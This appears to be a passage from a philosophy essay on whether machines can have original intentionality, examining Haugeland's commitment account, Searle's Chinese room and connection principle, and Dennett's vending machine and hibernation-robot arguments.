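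It isn't clear, though, that losing a meal is the same as being wrong. Suppose nine in ten yellow butterflies are poisonous. A bird that rejects them all avoids nine poisonings for every meal it loses, and it can't do better by colour alone. If its response means "poisonous", it is wrong one time in ten, but if it means "yellow" or "probably poisonous", it is right every time. The bird's diet and chance of surviving are the same on all three readings. The mechanism's history doesn't obviously favour one of them either. A defender of the biological view could say that "poisonous" is the right reading because the mechanism spread by keeping birds away from poison, but it also spread because yellow was a good enough sign of poison.

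If Toribio is right, a creature can misrepresent the world without being responsible for anything, and responsibility is needed only for mistakes that someone should have avoided. On Haugeland's account, the bird doesn't misrepresent anything, and we supply the mistake when we describe it. The example doesn't settle which of them is right, but it shows that the correctness condition needs defending, because the bird's behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

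### Why social norms fare no better

Social customs do allow an individual to be wrong. A visitor who kisses everyone on the cheek in a country where people shake hands has greeted them incorrectly, even if the visitor's body is working properly. But a whole society can't be wrong about how to greet people. If everyone started shaking left hands, that would become the correct way to shake hands. Haugeland calls such customs "instituted".

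Suppose everyone in a village calls cows on a distant hillside "deer". By the village's standards, they are all speaking properly. If "deer" means whatever the villagers properly call deer, then it means "deer or distant cow", and none of them has made a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to the word's meaning makes the apparent error correct. A theory based only on what a bird's mechanism normally responds to has the same problem.

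Haugeland wants an account on which everyone in the village could perform properly and still be wrong because of what is actually on the hill. Making the community larger or its customs stricter doesn't help, since the animals still play no part in determining what counts as a mistake.

### How a rook can prove a player wrong

If the villagers walked up the hill and saw the same animals from close up, they would call them cows. This alone doesn't show that they were wrong before. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains with a similar example that "that was a deer" and "this is a cow" conflict only if deer don't turn into cows. Someone who had no view about that could accept both. One observation can count against another only if people have standards about which combinations of observations are possible.

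Haugeland develops this idea with chess. Players need what he calls mundane skills, such as recognising a rook, moving it and seeing whether it has moved in a straight line. They also need constitutive skills, which let them tell whether what happens on the board accords with the game's constitutive standards. Those standards determine what can count as a rook or a move.

Suppose a player glances at a piece, takes it for a rook, and then sees it move diagonally, which rooks can't do. Perhaps it's a bishop with a chipped top, or the opponent is cheating, or the player misjudged the direction. The standards don't determine which of these is true, but they do rule out accepting everything at face value. If the piece began on a bishop's square and has moved diagonally ever since, many findings count against the one glance. Haugeland describes them figuratively as "ganging up" on it. So a player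 with good eyes who has followed every custom of the chess club can still be wrong, and the rest of the game can reveal the mistake.

This only works if the players can recognise things that their standards rule out. A diagonal rook move is conceivable, since anyone who knows the game could spot one, but it is impossible in chess. Haugeland calls the range of conceivable but impossible things the "excluded zone". If the standards excluded nothing, no observation could conflict with another.

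It also only works if the players insist on the standards. A player who reacted to the diagonal move by deciding that rooks sometimes move diagonally would never discover a mistake. Haugeland says that people who are committed to the standards won't put up with a violation. They either find out what went wrong and fix it or, if they can't, give up the game. He thinks animals and computers lack this commitment.

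Games and social customs may not be as different as Haugeland suggests. The rules of chess are customs too. When the queen gained its modern move in the late fifteenth century, nobody concluded that earlier players had been wrong about queens. And once the customs for greeting are in place, everyone can be wrong about a particular greeting, as when a whole court believes that an ambassador bowed when he stumbled.

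Haugeland could reply that the court is wrong about how the ambassador's body moved, not about etiquette. But a player who mistakes a bishop for a rook is also wrong about something physical, which lump of wood is on the square. A better contrast may be that the rules of chess connect each finding with many others, while the rules of greeting connect each finding with only a few. A long game also gives the players far more chances to catch a mistake than a single bow does. But that would be a difference of degree, and Haugeland presents it as a difference in kind.

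### From chess to science

Ordinary chess is a limited model of knowledge because the players themselves make its standards hold by moving legally. Finding that rooks move in straight lines therefore isn't much of a discovery. Haugeland gets from chess to science through a series of invented variants, leading to what he calls "empirical chess".

The point of such variants can be reconstructed in three steps. In the first, the pieces move by themselves, and the players only identify them and check that the moves are legal. In the second, the pieces are also so hard to identify that it takes training and special instruments to tell a rook from a bishop. In the third, nobody set up the game, and people are watching a natural process to find out whether it can be understood as chess. They can no longer make the standards hold, so if "rooks" keep turning up on the wrong squares and no amount of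 checking explains why, the process isn't chess.

Haugeland calls it an achievement to find a game that is playable at all, and he thinks this involves a kind of discovery about the world, different from discoveries within the game, such as that one's rook is indefensible. In some ways this is like the cipher machine example in his 1981 essay, where a codebreaker had to find a scheme that made sense of the output. But in 1981 the question was whether the scheme fitted. His later account also requires the people applying the scheme to be prepared to defend it against apparent failures and to abandon it if the failures continue.

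Science is Haugeland's main real example. In his interview with Pagondiotis, he says science differs from superstition because scientists put their claims at risk. They have skilled ways of getting experimental results, and their laws are compatible with only some of the conceivable results, so the results can conflict with the laws. He says astrology isn't credible because astrologers don't take this risk.

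In the 2002 essay, Haugeland distinguishes three ways for scientists to respond when something doesn't fit. They can ask whether they did the experiment correctly, or whether the procedure is a good test of the hypothesis. If neither helps, they can take the drastic step of asking whether the theory is wrong.

The history of phlogiston illustrates this. If burning metal gave off phlogiston, what was left should have weighed less, but it weighed more. A chemist could reasonably weigh it again, and then wonder whether something else had got into the sample. Some went further and suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. In the end chemists gave up the theory and concluded that phlogiston didn't exist, rather than that it was different from what they had thought. Haugeland says that objects can end a practice by failing to behave as it requires, but that in doing so they "annihilate themselves"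 as the objects they were.

### Two kinds of responsibility

Haugeland thinks the scientist's attitude takes two forms. Ordinary responsibility is "giving a damn" about whether theory and observation agree. It drives most research and usually succeeds, because scientists can explain most conflicts without giving up the theory. Authentic responsibility is facing the possibility of having to give up the whole theory. Haugeland takes the idea from Martin Heidegger, who wrote of "ownedness" or authenticity, and connects it with the crises that Thomas Kuhn described in the history of science.

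Authentic responsibility, which involves being willing to give up a theory, doesn't seem to be just a greater degree of ordinary responsibility. Ordinary responsibility does vary in strength, since one chemist might repeat an odd measurement twenty times and another only twice. But a chemist who spent thirty years defending phlogiston against every awkward result could have had as much ordinary responsibility as anyone, and still have been less able than a lazier colleague to imagine that there was no phlogiston.

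Authentic responsibility still depends on the ordinary kind. A chemist who dropped the theory after one bad measurement wouldn't be showing authentic responsibility, only a lack of interest in whether the theory could be saved. Giving up a theory is responsible only after a serious effort to make it work. But authentic responsibility is a different attitude, because it concerns whether to keep the standards rather than how to get things right by them.

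Haugeland doesn't require everyone to meet both conditions. He says that authentic responsibility is necessary "at least sometimes and in some people" for the kind of original intentionality that, so far as anyone knows, only humans have. This suggests that a technician who never doubts the theory can still have genuine thoughts about chemistry, as long as others would face up to a crisis.

Suppose a program reads the instruments in the technician's laboratory, and the chemists check its reports. On Haugeland's account, the reports would have derivative intentionality, because the chemists treat them as being about the samples. But relying on the chemists wouldn't give the program the technician's status, because the technician cares whether the readings are right and so meets the ordinary condition without help.

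### A chess program with everything but commitment

A harder case is a machine that has nearly everything on Haugeland's list. Suppose a chess program monitors a real board through a camera. It identifies the pieces, which is a mundane skill, and detects illegal moves, which is at least very like a constitutive skill. When the image appears to show a rook moving diagonally, the program checks it again and often finds that the piece was a bishop.

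On Haugeland's classification, this is still ersatz intentionality. He has no category between ersatz and ordinary intentionality for systems that meet most of the conditions, and his account offers a reason. Commitment is what makes a conflict between two findings count as a mistake that needs fixing. Without it, the program only has two outputs that differ and a routine that runs when they do, so its skills provide no genuine aboutness for commitment to add to.

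This position is reasonable, but it depends heavily on commitment being either present or absent. People give up on their standards at very different points. One player investigates every illegal-looking move, another lets some of them go, and a third will play on with almost any rules to avoid an argument. If the first player is committed and the third isn't, the second seems to be committed to some extent. Haugeland could say that any degree of commitment is enough for genuine intentionality. He would then need to say where commitment begins, and one candidate would be the chess program's checking of its images.

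In the 2006 interview he gives a more direct reason for thinking that no computer qualifies. All physical objects follow rules in a trivial sense, as the moon does by staying in its orbit. Computers follow rules in a more interesting sense, because people can write a rule in a suitable code and the computer will act on it. People are like this too to some extent, but they can choose whether to follow the rules they are given. Although a computer can let one program block another, it can't refuse to run the program with the highest priority if the code is well formed.

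Haugeland considers the reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of love, faith or conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. He calls this "absurd, and even vile". He thinks taking responsibility means recognising that one's orders and duty can differ, and deciding who one is. He says he is "quite confident" that computational machines can't take responsibility in this sense.

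The observation about priority doesn't support that confidence very well. Suppose a program's highest-priority instructions are to weigh the reasons for and against each request and turn down any request that seems wrong. The machine can't refuse to run this program, but refusing some requests is part of running it. A person's neurons don't refuse to fire either, but nobody concludes that the person can't refuse an order. Whether a language model that declines a task is refusing in the relevant sense is a separate question.

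Haugeland makes a similar point earlier in the same interview. Searle had imagined following English instructions for producing Chinese sentences, which he could do without understanding Chinese. Haugeland replied that this was beside the point, because Searle was only playing the part of the processor and the claim was about the whole system. By the same reasoning, the fact that a processor must execute its program doesn't show that the whole system can't take responsibility for anything. Haugeland may still be right that no computer can take responsibility, but he needs another argument, because objecting to treating human conscience as a kind of operating system doesn't show that none can.

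Mark Okrent, discussing Heidegger and Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who used Heidegger's work to criticise AI, distinguishes the question of what it is to be a thinker from the question of which things are thinkers. He argues that, if Heidegger is right, no program could be an answer to the first question, because thinking is not just manipulating symbols according to rules. But it doesn't follow that nothing running a program could think, since a machine might meet the conditions for thinking even though its program doesn't specify them.

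In Okrent's reading of Heidegger, a thinker must act towards goals and use tools as tools, which means using them as they should be used and because they should be used that way. Someone can successfully use a hammer as a paperweight, but that isn't what hammers are for. What a tool is for depends on social practice, not on what one user wants. A tiger hunts purposefully, but its hunting involves no standard for how tools should be used. Okrent finds nothing in these conditions that a digital computer couldn't satisfy.

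Haugeland would say that the conditions are too weak. If social practice alone fixes how people should use hammers, then people can't all be wrong about it, which is the flaw he found in social accounts of truth. But the form of Okrent's argument doesn't depend on the particular conditions. Even if no program could define commitment, that alone wouldn't show that no machine with a program could be committed.

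Matteo Colombo has tried to describe how a brain could come to have Haugeland's authentic intentionality. He hypothesizes that the standards that determine which objects a creature can represent reflect statistical regularities in the environments where its sensory systems evolved and develop. For example, light usually comes from above, and human vision seems to use this as a standard, which nobody chose, for telling bumps from hollows by their shading.

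An obvious objection is that Colombo has changed the meaning of "commitment", since a brain tuned to overhead light doesn't insist on overhead light. Colombo anticipates this and replies by appealing to "florid, self-conscious representing". That is the right place to look for an answer, because Haugeland's scientist has to treat the standard as a standard, which requires more than being shaped by it. Colombo describes his account as a beginning, and as an account of what enables authentic intentionality. Haugeland could accept that people need a certain kind of brain to take responsibility. He would have more difficulty if what enables them to do so could be explained entirely in computational terms, because it would then be unclear why a computer couldn't have the same ability.

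### Can the standards themselves be wrong?

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that, on Haugeland's account, people's most basic standards for a subject can never be false. Haugeland says that the standards determine when observations conflict with each other, but that an observation can never conflict with the standards themselves. The standards can only turn out to be unworkable, and changing them means changing the game.

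This fits phlogiston quite well and other cases badly. Suppose that by everyone's standards cats are animals, and it then emerges that everything people call a cat has always been a robot. On Haugeland's view, the discovery would show that there had never been any cats. But most people would probably say that cats had turned out to be robots. Atoms are a real example. Chemists once held that they were indivisible, and the word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but when physicists split atoms, they didn't conclude that atoms didn't exist.

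Haugeland could say that indivisibility was never one of the constitutive standards for atoms, whatever chemists believed. That would rescue the example, but it concedes most of the objection, because it means people can be wrong about their own standards. If so, changing the standards may just be a better attempt at the same game. The paper favours an account of this kind, in which the most general beliefs about a subject and the recognition of particular examples can correct each other.

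A related problem is that the comparison with chess is too strict for beliefs. Haugeland suggests that rationality is a constitutive standard for having beliefs, much as moving in straight lines is for rooks. If so, an irrational set of beliefs should be as impossible as a diagonal rook move. But people often have inconsistent beliefs, and others criticise them for it. Requiring a believer to be mostly rational would be more plausible, as Haugeland did in 1981 when he allowed an interpreted system to break each of his conditions occasionally. That would also bring back a condition that a system can meet to different degrees.

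### Is science the right model?

Haugeland chose scientific knowledge as his example because it is explicit and has been studied closely. He was convinced that basically the same case could be made for common sense, though perhaps with more work and less clarity. This is a large step, since science has elaborate procedures for checking results partly because people don't ordinarily work that way. Someone who sees that the kettle is boiling usually knows it without testing anything, and it's hard to say what "giving the whole thing up" would mean in that case.

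Other ways of getting reliable information involve no responsibility. The immunologist Irun Cohen has called the immune system cognitive, partly because it contains internal images of its environment. After an infection, memory cells keep a record of the microbe, and it's no accident that the record matches. If being reliably right about something is enough, the immune system seems to qualify.

Haugeland can answer this with the butterfly example. An immune system that attacks harmless pollen may be responding exactly as it was shaped to respond to molecules of that form. We can say that it mistook the pollen for a parasite, or that it correctly detected the molecule but its reaction was useless. Nothing in the immune system favours the first description. So the allergy example shows that information can be reliable without responsibility, but not that anything can be mistaken without responsibility.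 Someone who accepts Toribio's account of the birds will probably think that allergies are mistakes too.

A more sympathetic critic accepts Haugeland's account for thought about things in the world, but objects that it doesn't cover thought about thought itself. The claim that atoms are indivisible is at risk from experiments, but the claim that all genuine intentionality depends on commitment doesn't seem to be, because it is meant to describe what any thinker must be like. It's hard to say what would be in its excluded zone. So Haugeland's account doesn't explain how his own theory can be about intentionality. The critic proposes that individual people do think such thoughts, but from a standpoint outside the demands and risks of their ordinary lives.

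If that's right, commitment of the kind Haugeland describes isn't necessary for every sort of genuine thought. This wouldn't show that the birds have genuine thoughts, since they don't reflect on the nature of thinking. But it would limit the use of his account as a general test, because failing the test for empirical thought wouldn't show that a system had no genuine thoughts of any kind.

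## Searle's view: as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality

Haugeland puts a hunting cat in the same class as a chess computer, but Searle's most important distinction, between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, separates them. On his view, a thirsty cat really wants to drink, and would even if nobody had ever thought about what cats want. A chess computer doesn't want to win, though it is natural to say that it does. Searle thinks intrinsic intentionality is part of the biology of humans and some other animals, so the cat can have it without being committed to any standards.

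Searle insists that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality, much as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. On his view, a computer's "desire" to win isn't a weak or primitive version of a cat's desire to drink.

### Borrowed meaning is real meaning

Searle holds that derived intentionality, such as the fuel gauge's, is real, whereas as-if descriptions are literally false. If a satnav shows a car in the river when it is on a bridge, the driver's remark "The map is wrong" is literally true, but "It thinks we're in the river" is not. Searle doesn't object to remarks like the second as long as nobody takes them literally.

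Searle's early terminology encouraged people to confuse derived with as-if intentionality. Answering his critics in 1980, he contrasted intrinsic intentionality with "observer-relative" ascriptions, which included both the meaning of the German sentence "Es regnet" and the "beliefs" of thermostats. He separated the two in 1992 and explicitly warned against confusing them in *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997).

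Something can depend on observers and still be real. A ten-pound note has a certain mass whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. It really is money, and a shopkeeper who denied it would be wrong. Searle adds that people's treating it as money doesn't depend on observers in the same way. Likewise, a sentence depends on speakers for its meaning, but he thinks the speakers' thoughts don't depend on interpreters for theirs.

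Tree rings are a less obvious case. A book of directions to San Jose contains information because people can read it. People also say that tree rings contain information about the tree's age, but Searle classes this as an as-if description. The literal truth is that someone who knows about trees can work out the age by counting the rings. Searle accepts that "information" now has a technical sense in which tree rings and DNA really contain it, but he thinks information in that sense isn't about anything.

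Derived intentionality may be real, but Searle doesn't think it can explain how a mind works. Part of his reason is the circularity that Horst describes. If symbols in Ann's brain meant something only because she interpreted them, they couldn't explain how she thinks. And if they meant something only to a psychologist studying her, their meaning couldn't help produce her thoughts. An economist, by contrast, can use money to explain prices, because the people who treat it as money are part of what the economist is studying.

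### Water, stones and intestines

Searle denies that as-if descriptions are literally true mainly because people can describe anything this way. One can say that water running downhill "tries" to reach the bottom, "calculates" the slope and the size of the rocks, and "ingeniously" finds the easiest route. A stone dropped from a cliff falls a distance S = ½gt² in time t, and one could say that it follows this rule because it wants to reach the centre of the earth. Searle also quotes a pharmacology journal that describes the gut as a "highly intelligent organ" with a "highly developed decision making ability".

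Everything behaves with some regularity, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or pursuing a goal. If behaving that way were enough for intentionality, everything would have a mind. Searle regards this as absurd and concludes that really having intentionality must differ from merely behaving as if one had it.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that an as-if description is enough by itself. But it's possible to ask for more than that without going as far as Searle. Saying that the stone wants to reach the centre of the earth adds nothing to the formula. If the stone lands on a ledge, it stays there. If someone blocks a cat's route to its water bowl, the cat looks for another one, and a chess computer also changes its plan when its opponent blocks an attack. So someone could say that the computer has aims and the stone doesn't, without being committed to minds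 everywhere. (Dennett draws a line of roughly this sort, though he denies that anything has intrinsic intentionality.)

Searle would reply that flexible behaviour only makes the as-if description more useful to us. In 1980 he told Haugeland that a car engine is active in many rich ways but has no intentionality, whereas a human infant does much less and has it. He may be right, but the absurdity of saying that stones think shows only that stones differ from people, not whether a chess computer has intentionality.

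Searle argues that marks or electrical states are symbols only because people treat them as symbols. He is replying to cognitive scientists who say that a computer differs from a falling stone because the computer operates on symbols, whereas a formula merely describes the stone. By Searle's standard, even the stone can be a computer. If a stone dropped from a cliff takes three seconds to reach the bottom, the cliff is ½ × 9.8 × 3², or about 44, metres high. Someone who times the fall can therefore use the stone to calculate the height, although the stone hasn't worked anything out.

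### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people will infer that he didn't. Programs of this kind could give the same answer, and some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

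Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols passed in are a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes back are the answers. If the rules were good enough, nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

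Some critics replied that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees, and says that he understands stories well in English, less well in French, still less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he says that a computer's understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

The thought experiment doesn't obviously support this, because a program could contribute to understanding without being enough for it, as flour contributes to bread. Searle is more careful than his "zero" suggests. He says he hasn't demonstrated that understanding English involves anything more than manipulating symbols, and he grants that a program might play a part in understanding, though he sees no reason to believe that it does.

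These concessions don't commit Searle to saying that a computer understands a little. Flour is necessary for ordinary bread, but a bag of flour isn't slightly bread. Similarly, a machine could have something that understanding requires and still not understand anything. Anyone who argues that a machine partly understands because it meets some of the conditions has to show that understanding differs from bread in this respect. Aaron Sloman tried to show this by treating understanding as a bundle of separate abilities.

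Searle argues that adding a camera and motors to the computer makes no difference, because the man in the room would only receive more symbols he couldn't read. But he accepts that some rules would help the man understand. If a rule told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant, and Searle calls this a step towards understanding the language. So Searle allows for someone who has only begun to understand Chinese. But the man can begin only because he already knows what salt is and what it is to ask for it.

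### "Nobody ever suggested that the processor would understand"

Haugeland replies that Searle has taken over only the processor's job. In the interview by Haugeland and Pagondiotis, the system also includes a store of common-sense knowledge, a set of rules, and a way to receive and send sentences. The hope was that the whole system would understand Chinese.

Searle had already considered this reply. He imagines the man memorising the rules and the stored information, leaving the room, and doing all the work in his head. Everything in the system is now in the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle says the system doesn't either.

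I don't think this answers Haugeland. Suppose the man memorises the rules of a strong chess program in which numbers stand for all the pieces and squares, and someone elsewhere translates his numbers into moves on a board. He could beat a grandmaster without realising that he was playing chess. If we asked him whether his king was in danger, he'd have no idea what we meant. Yet his calculations would keep track of the danger and produce a defence. This shows that we can't find out what the memorised system is doing by asking the man, though it doesn't show that anything in his head understands chess.

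Searle also objects that the only reason to think the system understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He points out that a stomach also takes things in, processes them and produces an output. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that the system must understand, but Haugeland only needs to claim that the man's ignorance leaves the question open, and I think he is right about that.

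### Why Searle starts from consciousness

Searle's view rests on the Chinese room and on his claim that only something capable of consciousness can have intrinsic intentionality. An obvious difficulty is that most of a person's beliefs are unconscious most of the time. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. The fatty coating on the sleeper's nerve fibres is also unconscious, and it helps the brain to work, but it isn't about anything. Searle has to explain how the belief differs from the coating.

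His explanation relies on the way a thought picks out its object under one description and not another, so that a man can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle argues that the man's behaviour can't make his desire a desire for water rather than H₂O, because everything he does to get water is also a way of getting H₂O. It doesn't help if he says "I want water, not H₂O", because we'd then have to ask what makes his words mean what ours do. Searle thinks facts about neurons, described simply as neurons, don't amount to the difference between the two desires either.

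But during dreamless sleep, only neurons are active in the man's brain. Searle concludes that he has unconscious beliefs and desires only because his brain can produce the corresponding conscious ones. Similarly, a substance in a sealed bottle can be poisonous because of what it would do to anyone who drank it. Searle's connection principle says that an unconscious mental state must be the sort of state that could become conscious, even if brain damage or repression prevents it from doing so.

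Searle illustrates this with his dog Ludwig, who is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off walls. A scientist could describe Ludwig as unconsciously applying a rule about angles, speed and the elasticity of the ball. Searle denies that Ludwig follows any such rule, because it isn't the sort of thing he could become conscious of. Ludwig only behaves as if he were doing the mathematics, but he really does want to catch the ball and is trying to.

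Searle considers an objection about people whose brains have exactly the configuration that accompanies wanting water in everyone else. They look for water but cannot become conscious of wanting it. He replies that the configuration can produce a conscious desire and that something must be blocking it. A critic could use the same reasoning against him. If there were creatures like us who were conscious of the calculations that guide their hands when they catch a ball, we would have to say that our own calculations were the sort that could be conscious, and that something was blocking them. Whether we really follow the rules for those calculations would then depend on whether such creatures were possible.

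The connection principle also implies that a creature incapable of consciousness couldn't have beliefs or desires, however it behaved. Searle argues that if such a creature went looking for water, there would be no fact about whether it wanted water or H₂O, and that without such facts there is no intentionality.

The last step doesn't follow, because a meaning can be unsettled between some candidates and still exclude others. The six lines of Haugeland's cipher leave open whether "0" means five or six, but that doesn't mean "0" could mean anything. Likewise, even if it is unsettled exactly what the water-seeking creature is after, it isn't after sand. Searle would say that the problem is much worse, since W. V. Quine argued that behaviour leaves the meaning of every word unsettled, even between "rabbit" and "stage in the life history of a rabbit". But behaviour can still rule out "turnip"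 as a meaning of the same word.

Searle's example of his dog Ludwig makes the problem worse for his view. There may be no fact about whether Ludwig wants a tennis ball, a ball, or just the bouncing thing he likes to chase, but Searle is certain that Ludwig wants something. If a dog's desires can be somewhat indeterminate, we can't conclude from indeterminacy alone that an unconscious creature has no desires. Searle could say that Ludwig's experience settles what the dog wants, but he would have to explain how.

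### If consciousness comes in degrees

Searle compares consciousness to an on/off switch combined with a dimmer. A system is either conscious or not, but a conscious system can be more or less conscious. People are less conscious when drowsy than when wide awake, and dreams are usually less vivid than waking life.

For Searle, being more conscious isn't the same as having more intentionality. A drowsy passenger who wakes briefly and thinks "This is Crewe" has a thought that is wholly about Crewe. Searle also thinks that some conscious states aren't about anything. He says that a pain doesn't represent anything beyond itself, whereas Bourget holds that all conscious states have underived intentionality.

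The connection is closer for philosophers who identify original intentionality with phenomenal consciousness, the felt aspect of experience. Both characters in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue are attracted to this view. If it is right, and there are borderline cases of consciousness, then there are also borderline cases of original intentionality.

Searle's claim that consciousness is either on or off, like a switch, seems to rule out borderline cases. He admits that we may not know what to say about fleas and grasshoppers, but on this view that is only because we don't know whether they are conscious. He gives little support for the claim, though, and it doesn't fit easily with his view that intentionality is a biological phenomenon like lactation or photosynthesis, since biological processes often start gradually. A developing brain may likewise go through a stage when there is no fact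 about whether it is conscious yet, and there might then also be no fact about whether it has intrinsic intentionality.

None of this would be a reason to attribute intentionality to the thermostat. If consciousness is the source of intentionality, how close a system comes to having intentionality depends on how close it comes to being conscious, not on how many human abilities it has. A machine that could do nearly everything people do could still have no intentionality at all, even if a flea were a borderline case.

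Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher who commented on the 1980 paper, suggested that a future science might no longer use the idea of belief. Searle replied that even if that science put people and thermostats on a single continuum, people would still have beliefs, in our present sense of the word, and thermostats wouldn't. This is right, since the two ends of a continuum can be clearly different, but it leaves open how to classify anything in the middle.

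### Which causal powers?

Searle says that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and that anything else with intentionality must have equivalent powers. He allows that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff, just as something chemically different from chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. He regards both as empirical questions.

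But Searle doesn't say which powers matter, and he admits that he doesn't know how the brain produces mental states. Searle (1998) even allows that neurons and synapses may be the wrong units for explaining consciousness, though he is sure that some elements of brain anatomy are the right ones.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, accuses Searle of equivocating on the phrase "causal powers (at least) equal to those of brains", which can be read in at least two ways. If a machine needs all the powers of a brain, the Martians probably don't qualify. If it needs only whatever powers are enough for intentionality, the requirement is trivial, as Searle says it is meant to be, and we can't use it to determine whether a particular computer qualifies.

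Searle can fairly reply that his argument doesn't depend on knowing what the powers are, because he only has to show that running a program doesn't guarantee them. But then he has shown only that a program doesn't guarantee understanding, not that computers have none. In 1992 he says he is quite confident that his own computer is unconscious, but adds that neither he nor anyone else can prove it.

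In 1980 Haugeland challenged Searle on causal powers with a different thought experiment. A thin coating on a Chinese speaker's neurons stops them from firing. A demon who knows only English compensates by stimulating the neurons as if the others had fired. She would still understand Chinese, but Haugeland said that her neurons would no longer have the right causal powers. Searle replied that they would still have them and were just getting some help. He added that if the demon reproduces the causes, rather than describing them, he will also reproduce the effects.

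This concession is important because if a demon can do some of the neurons' work, perhaps tiny electronic devices could too. Searle agreed that whether silicon could take over from damaged parts of a brain was an empirical question. Suppose surgeons replaced more and more of the woman's neurons with such devices. We can't tell from Searle's account whether she would go on understanding Chinese throughout, stop suddenly at some point, or understand it less and less.

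Nobody knows enough about how brains produce thoughts to say whether a computer does part of the same job or none of it. Biologists can make this kind of judgment about photosynthesis because they know how the whole process works. For example, with the right chemicals, chloroplasts taken from a leaf can use light to split water and release oxygen without making any sugar, and biologists can say exactly which part of photosynthesis is happening.

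## The view that nothing has original intentionality

Searle thinks machines get any meaning they have from people, whose own thoughts don't get their meaning from anything else. Dennett agrees about machines but says people's thoughts also get their meaning from something else. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, he jokes that anyone who believes in original intentionality takes human beings to be "Unmeant Meaners", much as Aristotle took God to be the Unmoved Mover.

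The essay came out of a discussion with Jerry Fodor about how a state can misrepresent. Dennett suggested starting with a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor replied that such cases were irrelevant, because Searle was right that artifacts have only derived intentionality. This surprised Dennett, who had assumed Fodor was on his side, and he came to think the example showed exactly where they disagreed.

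### The vending machine in Panama

The machine accepts US quarters and can't tell them apart from Panamanian quarter-balboas. Dennett calls its accepting state Q when the machine is in the United States, and says that Q "means", roughly, that a US quarter is present. Certain worthless discs, called slugs, also put the machine into Q. Physics explains this as well as it explains why quarters do, so we can't tell from physics alone that accepting slugs is a mistake. If the machine were a detector of quarters or slugs, it would be right every time. Dennett says that it is a quarter detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

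In Panama the owners want the machine to accept quarter-balboas, so a US quarter now counts as a slug. Dennett calls the accepting state QB when it means that a quarter-balboa is present. The machine differs from one that the Panamanian government ordered specially only in its history and surroundings.

Dennett says that if the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise selected the machine to accept quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but once someone notices what it can do and puts it to work, its later acceptances mean that a quarter-balboa is present.

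Dennett also considers giving the machine a sort of memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States. If nobody resets it, the first Panamanian coin adds one to the total of quarters. Accepting that coin still isn't a mistake if the franchise-holder chose the machine for its new job, because the number on the counter needs interpreting just as much as the accepting state does.

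Fodor and Searle could accept all this about a vending machine. Dennett claims that the same rules apply to people. He imagines a planet exactly like Earth except that it has "schmorses", which the inhabitants call "horses" and which only biologists with special equipment can tell from horses. Someone moves a man there from Earth without his knowledge, and he sees a schmorse through a window. He may have mistaken it for a horse or correctly recognised a schmorse for the first time. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about what the man believes, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thinks there is no such fact if the rules we use for the machine don't settle the question.

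This goes further than the vending machine example, which shows only that facts outside a state can settle what it means. Tyler Burge holds a similar view about people, but assumes there is always a definite fact about what someone's thoughts mean. On a view like Burge's, the man's long history with horses might make his first belief on the new planet a false belief about a horse.

Another of Dennett's examples supports the stronger claim better. The members of a tribe call the explosive gas in their marshes "glug". The only such gas they have met is methane, but when someone shows them acetylene, they call that "glug" too. They are wrong if the word means methane and right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Nothing in their past behaviour favours one meaning over the other, nor does chemistry, because methane and gaseous hydrocarbons are both real kinds of gas. What they mean is plausibly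 indeterminate between the two, though they clearly don't mean water.

### The robot and its passenger

To support his point about people, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. A capsule in a fixed place would be in danger if someone built a motorway there, so the sleeper's best plan is to put it inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger. The sleeper can't steer, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots with the same mission and need to work out when to cooperate with them. Some of its projects might last a century and do the sleeper no good, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

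The robot can do far more than the vending machine. It learns from its errors and monitors its own states well enough to say what it takes them to mean. Dennett thinks these reports would probably be the best evidence we could easily get about what the states mean. But anyone who holds that no artifact can have original intentionality must say that the robot's plans derive all their meaning from its job of protecting the sleeper.

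Dennett then points out that people are in a similar position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Human bodies exist because bodies like them preserved genes, just as the robot exists to preserve the sleeper. People can ignore their genes' "interests", for example by deciding not to have children, but the robot can also neglect its sleeper. So if the robot's intentionality is derivative because of how the robot came to exist, people's intentionality is derivative too.

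This argument works only against people whose reason for denying that the robot has original intentionality is that somebody designed it for a purpose. Searle has a different reason. He would allow that an artifact could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's, so he can say that evolution gave people those powers and the engineers didn't give them to the robot.

Dennett reports another answer from Fred Dretske, who thought that an artifact couldn't have original intentionality when it was created but might acquire it by learning. Engineers assign the functions they plan for, but a robot's training could give its states functions that nobody assigned. Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between a learning period, when a state can't yet misrepresent anything, and the time after it, and he questioned whether anything marks the end of that period.

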